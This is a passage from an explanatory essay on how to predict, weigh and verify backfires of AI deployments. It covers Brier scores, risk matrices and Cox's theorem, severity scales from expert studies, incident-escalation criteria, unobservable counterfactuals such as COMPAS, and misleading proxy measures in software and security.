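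Requiring a second method to agree with the first can reduce false alarms. If the second method has the same hit and false-alarm rates and its errors are independent of the first's, about 13 deployments will be flagged by both. About 5 of those will backfire, which is only half of all the backfires. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, since a workshop and an expert panel may well draw on the same few published studies.

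Some methods produce probabilities, which also need to be calibrated. When a calibrated forecaster gives deployments a 20 percent chance of backfiring, about 20 percent of them do. Calibration isn't enough, because a forecaster who knew that 10 percent of all deployments backfire could give every deployment a 10 percent chance and be perfectly calibrated without identifying which ones are riskier.

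The Brier score rewards forecasters both for calibration and for telling cases apart. To calculate it, we take the difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a backfire and 0 otherwise, then square the differences and average them. Lower scores are better. Here are three ways to forecast the same 100 deployments:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 10% for every deployment | 0.090 |
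| 21% if flagged, 5% if not | 0.084 |
| 70% if flagged, 5% if not | 0.167 |

The flags improve the score only slightly, even when the forecaster interprets them correctly. The last forecaster mistakes a method that catches 70 percent of backfires for one whose warnings come true 70 percent of the time, and so scores much worse than someone who ignores the flags.

Most studies of forecasting score predictions in other ways. The Social Science Prediction Platform (2025), which hosted the 100 projects, ranks people by the average size of their errors. This is sensible for most experiments, but it can rank a forecast that misses a backfire above one that predicts it. If the tutor lowers students' scores by 1.5 points, someone who predicted a gain of 1 point is off by 2.5, and someone who predicted a loss of 5 points is off by 3.5. The first person ranks higher, even though only the second would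 have warned the district that the tutor could lower scores.

### What a fair comparison would require

To compare the five approaches fairly, researchers would need separate teams to apply them to the same deployments before launch, with similar time and money. Each team would give a probability for the same outcome, in the same population, by the same date. The deployments should include ordinary ones that nobody was worried about, and each would need a comparison group to show whether it had backfired. The researchers should also include a team that knows only the base rate, since an elaborate method that can't predict better than that team isn't worth the extra time and money.

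A study comparing two prediction methods would have to be large. With 10 backfires among 100 deployments, one method might catch 7 and the other 5 by luck. Researchers would need nearly 100 backfires to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between hit rates of 70 and 50 percent, if the two methods' misses were unrelated. If 10 percent of deployments backfire, that means studying nearly 1,000 deployments, all with comparison groups.

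None of the studies above comes close to this, and probably no one has attempted it. Even the evidence on expert judgement comes mostly from quick individual guesses. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), for instance, the experts spent a median of 29 seconds on each prediction. A panel that follows IDEA, with its discussion and second estimates, might do considerably better. Case studies, dark logic models and scenarios have mostly explained or classified harms that had already happened, or suggested harms without anyone later checking whether they occurred.

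Staged deployment is hard to compare with other prediction methods because a pilot already includes some of the effect it is supposed to predict. It should usually be more accurate, but its results come months later, after some people have been exposed to the risk. A fair test would compare the pilot's results with those of the full release, but few deployers keep a comparison group long enough to do this.

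Researchers could run a smaller test now, using trials of AI tools that are already under way. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) turns published plans for studies, most of them randomised trials, into forecasting questions and checks the answers against the results. Researchers could do the same here, randomly assigning each forecaster to receive past cases, a dark logic model, scenarios or no help. Each forecaster would estimate the chance that the tool makes its intended outcome worse. A few dozen trials could show whether any of the three materials makes forecasts more accurate, but would be too few to establish how many backfires each one helps forecasters catch. The school district could contribute its own trial by publishing the design before the September lottery and keeping the January results private until the forecasts are in.

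## How to weigh a mild, common backfire against a rare, catastrophic one

A hit rate counts every backfire equally, so a method's hit rate falls as much when it misses a tutor that lowers scores by a point as when it misses a system that blacks out a country. Anyone deciding which deployments to test, delay or stop also needs to know how bad each backfire would be. Three invented cases illustrate this. An AI tutor slightly lowers the year-end maths scores of 200,000 pupils. An AI triage tool, which helps hospitals decide which emergency patients to treat first, causes 5 deaths a year. An AI system that protects a power grid has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a failure that kills 10,000 people. We assume for now that none of these systems has any benefits to weigh against the harms.

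| | People harmed in a typical year | Expected deaths per year | Deaths in a worst-case year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Triage tool | 5 | 5 | About 12 |
| Grid system | 0 | 1 | 10,000 |

The tutor is the worst of the three by number of people harmed, the triage tool by expected deaths, and the grid system by worst case. More data wouldn't settle which is worst, because all three rankings use the same facts.

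### Five ways to weigh harm

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possibilities. The best argument for minimizing it is that doing so keeps total harm down for anyone who makes many decisions. If a government approved 10,000 independent grid systems like this one, it should expect about 10,000 deaths a year, compared with 50,000 from the same number of triage tools. Expected harm also gives every death the same weight, whether someone dies alone in a hospital or alongside thousands of others.

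Lost marks and lost lives are hard to compare without a common unit. Suppose a government would spend $10 million to prevent one death. Five deaths then weigh as much as $50 million, so the tutor is worse than the triage tool if the lost learning costs each pupil more than $250 over a lifetime. Nobody knows that cost precisely, but economists can try to estimate it.

Other people would rank the cases by worst-case severity. Ten thousand deaths in a week can overwhelm hospitals and local government, and so do more damage than the same number spread over decades. The probabilities of rare disasters are also unreliable. The grid system hasn't run long enough for anyone to measure a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, so that figure must come from an engineer's model. If there is a 1 percent chance that the true risk is 1 in 10, the expected deaths rise from 1 a year to about 11, which is more than the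 triage tool causes.

But that calculation is a reason to estimate expected harm more carefully. A pure worst-case rule ignores probability, so it treats a 1 in 10 chance of disaster like a 1 in a billion chance, and people can imagine a disaster for almost any system. A more workable version limits the probability of catastrophe and compares expected harm among the systems below that limit. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

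A third approach treats some harms as so severe that no number of small harms can outweigh them. Most people think it would be wrong to let someone die to spare any number of people a mild headache. On this view, the triage tool is worse than the tutor even if the tutor has a billion users. The view is appealing because nobody with a headache has nearly as strong a complaint as the person who would die.

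Risk makes this position hard to defend. School buses occasionally kill someone, but we run them so that children can learn subjects such as maths. Defenders can reply that a tiny risk of death is only a small harm to each passenger. But if the hospitals treat a million emergency patients a year, the triage tool also exposes each of them to only a 1 in 200,000 risk of death, so the threshold no longer protects the five who die.

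A backfire that is mild on average can also do serious harm to a small share of people. Suppose the tutor lowers every score by 1.5 points, scores have a standard deviation of 20, and the pass mark is one standard deviation below the average. About 3,800 of the 200,000 pupils would then fail a test they would otherwise have passed. If failing means repeating a year, the harm to those pupils is serious.

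Some people give extra weight to irreversible harm, because we can correct other mistakes once we learn about them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, assess irreversibility separately from severity. They ask whether anyone can contain the harm, regain control of the system, restore the technology to its earlier state, and restore society to its earlier state.

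When a harm is reversible, the cost of repair limits the damage. If $100 of extra lessons would restore each pupil's lost marks, the tutor does at most $20 million of damage. But this assumes that somebody notices the loss and pays for the lessons. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations that abandoned harmful algorithms seldom repaired earlier decisions. Giving permanent harms extra weight also risks double-counting, since we consider death so severe partly because it is permanent.

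The last option is to report a profile, like the table above, without calculating a total. Readers can then apply their own values, and nobody can hide a contestable judgement inside a score. A profile settles the comparison when one deployment is worse in every column. None of the three cases is worse in every column, so somebody still has to choose between them, and may do so by a rule they never state. It is therefore best to publish the profile with the rule the decision-maker applied.

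### Why severity levels can't be added

Most organisations have no reliable probabilities or death counts, so they rate the likelihood and severity of each risk as low, medium or high and look up its priority in a coloured grid called a risk matrix. The British government's AI toolkit, for example, has users rank risks by likelihood and severity. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists the apparent attractions of matrices: they are simple, people understand traffic-light colours at once, and a team with little data can still fill one in.

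Severity levels usually form an ordinal scale, which ranks harms but doesn't measure how far apart they are. Adding levels together can therefore produce nonsense. Suppose level 3 covers 1 to 99 deaths and level 5 covers more than a million. Two level-3 accidents would total 6, more than a single level-5 accident, although together they kill fewer than 200 people.

Which deployment has the worse average harm can also depend on the numbers we assign to the severity levels. Suppose deployment A is certain to cause level-3 harm, while deployment B has a 60 percent chance of causing level-1 harm and a 40 percent chance of causing level-5 harm. If we number the levels from 1 to 5, A averages 3 and B averages 2.6, so A looks worse. If we instead number them 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, which keeps them in the same order, A averages 100 and B about 4,000, so B looks worse.

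Adding levels does make sense if each step up the severity scale means ten times as much harm and each step up the likelihood scale means ten times the probability. Adding the two levels is then equivalent to multiplying harm by probability, which gives a rough estimate of expected harm. The estimate is very rough because each level covers a tenfold range, so two risks with the same sum can differ almost a hundredfold.

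### What goes wrong in risk matrices

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent. They can give very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Two users can also reach opposite ratings for the same risk, because they have to interpret the likelihood and severity levels. The ratings are also a poor basis for dividing a safety budget.

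Matrices do especially badly when common harms are mild and rare harms are severe, as with the tutor and the grid system. Cox found that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. To see how, suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 is "high". The matrix rates a risk as low priority if neither figure is high and as medium if one is.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Priority |
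|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| Moderate on both | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

The matrix gives the largest of these risks the lowest priority. A team choosing between any two of them would do better by tossing a coin than by following the matrix.

Redrawing the matrix can't fully solve the problem, as Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. On a graph of likelihood against severity, risks with the same expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a more severe harm must be less likely for the product of the two to stay the same. The cells of a matrix have horizontal and vertical edges, so these curves always cut across them.

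Cox therefore set only three conditions. Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. A small increase in likelihood and severity should never move a risk straight from green to red. Risks of equal size should get the same colour, at least at the extremes. Only one three-colour design for a three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions. The lowest-likelihood row and the lowest-severity column are green, the cell with the highest likelihood and severity is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

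Both systems are green on this matrix, the grid system because its failure is so unlikely and the tutor because its harm is so mild. Even when a matrix meets Cox's conditions, a decision-maker can't tell from it which of the two matters more.

### The Delphi study's severity scale

Saeri and colleagues, whose Delphi study estimated the severity of 24 AI risks, used a more detailed scale. It describes each of five levels of harm in ten different areas. Three of the areas are shown here in shortened form:

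| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
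| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

Each severity level covers a very wide range of harm. An accident that kills 100 people and one that kills a million are both at level 4. If engineers reduced the death toll of the grid system's worst failure from 10,000 to 200, the system's severity rating wouldn't change.

Levels 4 and 5 also have a gap between them. A loss of $50 billion fits neither, and the scale for property damage has the same gap. Catastrophic losses originally started at $10 billion, but the experts who tested the survey thought this was too low, partly because existing estimates of yearly cybercrime losses were higher. The researchers raised the figure to $100 billion and left level 4 as it was. They decided that a sixth level would make the survey harder without making it much more precise.

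Saeri and colleagues doubt that a given level means the same thing in every area. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million that marks the same level. The financial figures don't match the deaths either. At the bottom of level 4, 100 deaths correspond to $100 million, or $1 million each. At the top, a million deaths correspond to $10 billion, or $10,000 each. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a million deaths are 100 times as bad as the $100 billion loss that also counts as catastrophic.

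This affects how we should read the study's probabilities. If two experts each give a risk a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, one may be thinking of a million deaths and the other of a financial crisis. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever area was easiest to quantify.

The study also averages the severity levels. Dangerous AI capabilities, competitive races, and weapons and cyberattacks all had a mean severity of 3.49, but the panel thought dangerous capabilities were more likely than competitive races to cause a catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophes would rank dangerous capabilities above competitive races, and would find the full distributions, which the study also reports, more useful than the means.

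The scale measures mild, widespread harms poorly. Over-reliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but 20th by severity. This may be partly because every expert could name any risk as a top concern, but only those who knew about a risk rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the experts may worry about things the scale doesn't fully capture. That seems likely, since none of the ten areas covers lost skills, lost learning or emotional dependence.

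Harm to AI systems themselves also had no area of its own. The researchers left those ratings out of their charts and warned readers not to conclude from the low scores that the risk was unimportant. The same caution seems sensible for over-reliance.

The invented tutor has no obvious place on the scale either. If lost earnings count as financial loss, the harm to a pupil who loses $250 is negligible, but the total for all 200,000 pupils is $50 million, which is substantial. The rating therefore depends on whether the assessor counts one pupil's loss or everyone's, and a scale needs a rule for which to count before anyone uses it.

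### Methods that use only the order

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) try to compare harms without assuming how far apart the ranks of severity are. For each category of harm, they calculate the share of cases at each rank and plot rank against the cumulative share of cases. The area under the curve is their index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when more cases have high ranks.

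The method needs only an order as its input, but the area works out as

index = (average rank − ½) ÷ number of ranks

Moving a case up one rank therefore adds the same amount anywhere on the scale. The index relies on the assumption of equal spacing that the researchers wanted to avoid, although they never have to state it.

The main demonstration by Vei and colleagues also ranks the people harmed rather than the harms. It uses 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository, and ranks nine groups of people, from artists and content creators at the bottom to the general public at the top. So an injury to an artist counts for less than the same injury to a member of the public. Vei and colleagues offer this order only as an illustration. Under this order, political and economic harm scores highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm scores lowest, at 0.51.

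The ranking of categories hardly changed when the researchers swapped up to five pairs of neighbouring groups or randomly removed a fifth of the annotations. But with the most extreme orderings of the groups, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. The method is stable once users roughly agree on whose harm matters most, but it can't help them reach that agreement.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) extends this work to the MIT AI Incident Tracker. It uses a version with 1,498 incidents, each rated for severity from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. Each kind has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description.

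Economists use a Lorenz curve to show how unevenly a single quantity, such as income, is distributed. A Lorenz zonoid does this for several quantities at once. For each kind of harm, the researchers count the incidents at each of the five positive levels, separately for the three types of rating. For every possible combination of levels, they calculate its share of the incidents under each type of rating and plot the three shares as a point. The zonoid is the solid shape that encloses all the points. It is larger when incidents are concentrated at a few levels, and an index based on its volume expresses that concentration as a single number.

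| Kind of harm | AI Harmonics index, direct harm | Volume index, all three ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Civil rights | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Financial | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Physical | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Environmental | 0.25 | 0.66 |

The volume index ranks the ten kinds of harm in exactly the reverse order of the AI Harmonics ranking for direct harm. Environmental harm comes top because nearly every incident has the same low rating for it, and bunching at the bottom of the scale raises the index as much as bunching at the top. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't mean greater severity or more people affected, but they still suggest that the top categories may deserve closer attention. The warning is more convincing, because a regulator who followed the index would start with the harms that the incidents in the tracker had hardly caused.

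A simpler remedy is to use the highest severity level, which requires only that the levels be ranked. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) applies this rule to six language models' answers to 200 real questions from patients. Three other models rated each answer from 0 to 5 on six kinds of risky language, such as doses and overconfident claims. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin rates 5, while suggesting a saline rinse rates 1. An answer's overall risk is its highest rating. The paper also counts the kinds of risky language in each answer, to distinguish answers with several dangers from those with one.

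The study only partly follows its own principle. Doshi averages the three judges' ratings and then averages the scores for each model, which again assumes that the ratings are equally spaced. Taking the median of the three judges' ratings would have avoided the first average.

The averages also hide differences in the types of risk the models pose. All six models averaged between 1.24 and 1.43, so the three medical models looked about as risky as the three general ones. But two of the medical models scored lower than their general counterparts for talk of high-risk drugs and higher for overconfident claims. A hospital choosing between them would learn more from the scores for each type of risk than from the average.

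For the three invented cases, the maximum-severity rule gives the same result as ranking by the worst case. It never ranks the tutor first, no matter how many pupils use it.

### Small harms that add up

Regulators' rules on which incidents companies must report can easily miss harms that are small for each person. Gomez and colleagues proposed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then tested them on ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two for an alert and three for neither. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack.

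Two of the harder cases involved many small harms. At the peak of one, people used the AI chatbot Grok to create about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, but the researchers rated the whole pattern 4 or 5. In the other, OpenAI reported that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Both cases qualified for escalation because one criterion is that incidents with a common cause count together. The European Union already requires banks to group related computer failures in this way.

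The test has weaknesses. The researchers applied criteria they had written themselves, and other assessors might have judged differently. Their account of severity is also inconsistent, because they report elsewhere that neither case reached level 4 in any category of harm. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no rule for combining categories and described distress and loss of dignity poorly.

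The 500,000 figure is not an estimate of harm either. It is the number of people who might be at risk, and many of them would have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT. Gomez and colleagues accept that nobody can establish what would have happened without a single conversation, but a comparison of large groups of similar people, which nobody has made yet, might show whether using the chatbot made such symptoms more common.

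Some laws would not cover deaths that happened slowly enough. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, sets one of the thresholds that Gomez and colleagues examined. It is met only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The hypothetical triage tool would take more than ten years to kill that many people, and no single incident would reach the threshold.

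Grouping incidents works only if there are separate incidents. The tutor's harm is a standing condition, meaning an ongoing harm that is mild for each person, spread over many people, and not marked by any single event. A rule that requires a distinct event before escalation will never catch this kind of harm, while a rule that requires escalation whenever such a harm exists will trigger constantly, and people will learn to ignore it.

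Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring for these cases. Banks accept that some fraud will happen, track their losses against a baseline, and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. To do the same for AI, companies would first have to agree on categories of harm so their figures were comparable. They would then measure those harms continuously and report when one spiked suddenly, kept rising or crossed a threshold.

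This would be clearly better than waiting for an event, but it could still miss a backfire. Suppose the tutor lowers scores by 1.5 points from the first week, and the company takes its baseline in the second. The figures stay flat because the baseline already includes the drop. The baseline therefore has to come from similar people who don't have the system or, less reliably, from the period before launch.

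A harm this widespread is fairly easy to measure with a comparison group. If the company withheld the tutor from 10,000 randomly chosen pupils, it could estimate the average effect to within about 0.4 points, provided the pupils didn't influence one another. Monitoring can't measure the grid system's risk this way. There is a 99.5 percent chance that the catastrophic failure won't happen in 50 years, so 50 years without one would be almost no evidence that the risk is small.

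AI companies may also choose not to look for early warning signs. They hold most of the data on these signs but have the least incentive to report them, which is why Gomez and colleagues favour mandatory reporting. Gomez and colleagues also note that companies will use different baselines if each chooses its own. A regulator could reduce both problems by setting the baseline itself and requiring companies to publish results for the comparison group.

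### Benefits and who receives them

Severity scales leave out benefits, but few people would deploy a system that had none. Suppose the grid system also prevents ordinary blackouts that would otherwise kill 3 people a year. It then saves a net 2 lives a year on average, so it isn't a backfire if we judge it by expected deaths, but it still makes the worst case much worse. The choice of rule can therefore determine whether a deployment counts as a backfire. It seems clearest to judge a backfire by the expected outcome and report the chance of disaster next to it, so that an average improvement doesn't hide the risk.

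Subtracting harms from benefits is less comfortable when they fall on different people. Suppose the triage tool causes 5 deaths a year but prevents 12. If we add up lives, the hospitals should keep it. But if the 5 are mostly patients who speak little English and whose symptoms the tool misreads, they could fairly object that the hospitals are sacrificing them to save other people. The 12 could make the same objection if the hospitals withdrew the tool.

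If the hospitals know who is at risk, they may not have to choose. They could have a nurse assess patients who need an interpreter and use the tool for everyone else. They would not have found this option by looking only at the total of 7 lives saved, because the total doesn't show who died.

When no such remedy exists, one option is to give more weight to people who are already worse off. Suppose the tutor in the earlier example raises the scores of two thirds of pupils by 4 points and lowers those of the other third, who were already behind, by 2. Despite the average gain, a district should reject the tutor if it thinks a point lost by a struggling pupil matters more than four times as much as a point gained by someone else. People will disagree about the right weight, but the calculation shows how large it must be to justify rejecting the tutor.

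Gomez and colleagues suggest a similar adjustment, rating an incident as more severe when the victims are especially vulnerable, such as children or people with a history of psychosis. They acknowledge that severity scales involve value judgements. Thresholds work better for deaths and property damage, which are easy to count, than for diffuse harms, which may fall mainly on marginalised groups.

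The people who choose a system also tend not to be the ones it harms. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study thought users and the public were most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with those risks to developers and governments. That is a good reason to involve the people at risk in setting the weights as well as estimating the probabilities.

### A rare harm in the school district

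The district could face this problem with a single product. Suppose its trial suggests that the tutor raises scores by 2 points and turns up no dangerous replies to pupils in distress. Giving the tutor to all 4,800 pupils would then raise scores by a total of 9,600 points, but a trial of that size can't rule out as many as 12 dangerous replies a year across the district.

If the board relied on expected harm alone, it would have to decide whether one dangerous reply was worse than 400 pupils each losing 2 points, a total of 800. Many parents would refuse to make that comparison, and a board that cared most about the worst case would probably reject the tutor.

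The board can first ask how easily it could reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues note that decision-makers may want to focus on risks they can reduce, though they didn't ask their experts how easily AI risks in general could be reduced. The vendor could restrict the tutor to maths and have it alert a school counsellor whenever a pupil seems distressed. The district could test these changes before the wider release by having adults pose as distressed pupils and send the tutor several thousand messages. It could also decide in advance to suspend the tutor in every school after a single dangerous reply to a real pupil, until the vendor finds the cause.

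## What evidence shows that a deployment will backfire, or has

One dangerous reply is enough to justify suspending the tutor, because anyone who reads it can see the harm. Lost learning is much harder to see, so people can claim it where it didn't happen and overlook it where it did. Suppose a newspaper reports that the same tutor backfired in a neighbouring district, where maths scores fell by 2 points after the schools bought it. Before the school board acts on the report, it needs answers to seven questions:

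- What did the neighbour want the tutor to improve, and did anyone write it down before the results came in? Otherwise a critic can search for whatever got worse. If a district tracks 20 unrelated measures and the tutor affects none of them, there is still a 40 percent chance that at least one will show a decline that is significant at the 5 percent level.
- Do the scores measure the final outcome or a stand-in for it? Scores on the tutor's own exercises don't show what pupils can do without it.
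- What would have happened without the tutor? If scores fell by 3 points in similar schools that didn't have it, the tutor may have prevented part of the decline.
- Did people have time to adapt? An early drop may only mean that teachers were still learning the software, and an early gain may come from novelty.
- Who gained and who lost? An average loss of 2 points could mean that every pupil lost 2 points, or that a fifth of them lost 10.
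- Did the tutor affect people who didn't have it? If the neighbour moved its best maths teachers to the schools with the tutor, pupils elsewhere would do worse, and a comparison between the schools would flatter the tutor.
- When does the finding expire? METR's measured slowdown had probably become a speed-up within a year, so a finding needs a date for testing again.

A claim that fails one of these tests may still be true. The newspaper could be right about the tutor even if its only evidence is a drop in scores, but the board should respond to the report by looking for better evidence, not by cancelling the contract.

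Nobody can measure the result of a deployment that hasn't happened, so a prediction that it will backfire has to meet a different standard. The person making the prediction should still name the outcome, comparison, date and groups, but should also say in advance what result would prove it wrong and show that the proposed cause could be strong enough to reverse the benefit.

### What each approach can contribute

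| Approach | What it needs | Tests it can meet | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Records of the aim, the result and a comparison group | All seven for the old deployment, if somebody evaluated it well | The new product or setting may differ |
| Reasoning from causes | A model of how people respond, with measurable thresholds | Names the outcome, subgroups and spillovers to check | Calculates a counterfactual without observing one |
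| Scenarios | A varied group that includes the people affected | Suggests subgroups, spillovers and slow changes to check | Provides no measurements |
| Expert elicitation | A precise question, and experts who have done well on similar ones | Fixes the intention, outcome and horizon in advance | Estimates the counterfactual from judgement |
| Staged deployment | A comparison group, enough people and the ability to withdraw | Intention, final outcome, counterfactual and large subgroups | Often too short to show adaptation and too small to show effects on society |

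Only staged deployments and well-evaluated past cases can supply a measured counterfactual. The other approaches can still improve a trial by suggesting what to measure. *Evaluating unintended consequences* describes a workshop of 14 policymakers and evaluators. Participants pointed out that randomised trials can track only a limited number of outcomes, which researchers define beforehand, so they probably miss many unintended effects.

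### Counterfactuals that nobody can observe

For some decisions, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. COMPAS, a program that American courts and parole boards use, estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. If a board refuses someone parole because of a high score, nobody can find out whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, show how this can distort the evidence. They imagine that a more accurate algorithm replaces COMPAS, and consider the cases in which the two would disagree:

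| New algorithm | COMPAS | Would the person commit a serious crime? | What people learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Refuse | Yes | The crime happens, and the new algorithm gets the blame |
| Release | Refuse | No | Nothing, because nobody investigates |
| Refuse | Release | Yes | Nothing, because the person is in prison |
| Refuse | Release | No | Nothing, because the person is in prison |

Suppose the new algorithm prevents 30 serious crimes in a year and allows 10 that COMPAS would have prevented. Journalists could report all 10 and none of the 30, so the algorithm would seem to have backfired even though it reduced crime. The same gap in the evidence would make an algorithm that denied release to almost everyone look better than it is, because it would rarely make a visible mistake.

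Lehner and Yeo suggest giving boards both algorithms' recommendations for a while. If a board released someone against the new algorithm's advice and that person committed a crime, a review would show that the new algorithm had been right. But the board couldn't learn what the people it kept in prison would have done if released.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how often people denied parole would have reoffended, even though they can't observe what any one of them would have done. Suppose two parole boards take cases in turn, so their cases are alike. The strict board releases 50 of every 100 people, of whom 10 reoffend. The lenient board releases the same kinds of people plus 10 more, and 14 of its 60 reoffend. The extra 10 people must account for about 4 of those who reoffend, a rate of 40 percent. This method works for borderline cases, but it can't estimate the rate for people whom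 both boards would refuse.

Even when people can observe mistakes, they notice some kinds far more often than others. Lehner and Yeo illustrate this with invented figures for radiologists who use AI to look for cancer. Among 1,000 patients, the AI leads the radiologists to find 25 cancers they would have missed and to miss 10 they would have found. Missed cancers usually prompt a review but correct diagnoses rarely do, so the hospital learns of about 8 of the 10 misses and probably none of the 25 successes. The cases it knows about would suggest a backfire, even though the radiologists found 15 more cancers with the AI than they would have without it.

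Something similar may have happened to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company. In September 2023, a study reported that its taxis in San Francisco caused 94 percent fewer accidents than human-driven ride-hail taxis. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise taxi, which dragged them about 20 feet. California withdrew Cruise's licence, partly because of the accident and partly because the state's regulator accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. GM took the taxis off the road everywhere. The accident by itself showed that the taxi had done something a human driver probably wouldn't have, but it didn't show that the taxis had made the roads more dangerous.

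Asking professionals what they would have decided without the AI isn't a reliable way to find out. Lehner and Yeo cite evidence that experts overrate their own accuracy, and they expect experts who see an AI's mistake to believe wrongly that they would have avoided it. It is better to have a radiologist record her diagnosis before she sees the AI's. This takes more of her time, and she may work less carefully if she knows a second opinion is coming, but it is a much better guide than her memory to what she would have decided alone.

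### When a stand-in misleads

*Evaluating unintended consequences* mentions an initiative to increase the number of swims per square foot of swimming pool. Suppose a town has two 5,000-square-foot pools, one with 300 swims a day and the other with 200. If the town closes the quieter pool and 50 of its daily swims move to the other, the closure looks like a success by that measure, because swims per square foot rise by 40 percent, even though total swims fall by 30 percent.

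AI has made this problem worse in software, because it speeds up the activities that are easiest to count. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and estimated the combined effect of three generations of AI tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Developers who used all three wrote about 17 times as much code. Their commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180 percent, the number of projects they worked on by 50 percent, and their releases of finished software by only 30 percent.

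This study, reported by MIT Sloan, found a smaller gain than you would expect from the coding figures, but not a backfire. If a company expected releases to rise as much as commits, its rebound ratio would be 1 − 30/180, or 0.83. In the Turkish maths trial, by contrast, practice scores rose while later test scores fell, so judging learning by practice scores would get both the direction and the size of the effect wrong.

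Demirer and colleagues explain the smaller gain by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra code is of little use without extra review. A simplified version of their model has one stage, at which code and review count equally:

output = ((*c*⁻³ + *h*⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3)

Here *c* is the amount of code and *h* is the amount of human review, both relative to their levels before AI. If *h* stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. A company that wants more finished software may therefore gain more from hiring reviewers than from buying a faster coding agent.

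The study also shows how hard it has become to find a comparison group that doesn't use AI. Many developers with no recorded AI use now use it privately, so the study matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Other things could have changed during that year, but it is reassuring that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption.

If the aim is software that people use, the number of releases is itself a proxy. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, and their data leave out most of the software companies write for their own use.

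### Has using AI to find flaws made software less safe?

All seven tests apply to a dispute that became urgent in 2026. AI models can now find security flaws in software much faster than people can fix them. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Critics worry that maintainers can't keep up, that attackers will find the same flaws, and that hurried repairs will break things.

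In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic hopes that AI will help defenders find and fix flaws faster. But finding and fixing flaws are proxies for the final outcome, which is less damage from attacks. An outage caused by a repair counts towards a backfire if the aim is also to keep software running reliably, but is a side effect if the aim is only to prevent attacks.

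The most common figures in the debate are poor measures of safety. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that researchers had publicly recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November. Many of these flaws had existed for years before anyone found them, so the count doesn't mean that software got worse.

The share that attackers exploit is more informative, but it can also mislead. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of the year, 10 percent more than in the previous six months. The number of recorded flaws grew by 45 percent, so newly exploited flaws fell to 1.4 percent of the number recorded. Recording many more harmless flaws would lower this percentage again without making anyone safer. The percentage had been falling since late 2023, when it was 2.7 percent, so Glasswing can't have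 started the decline.

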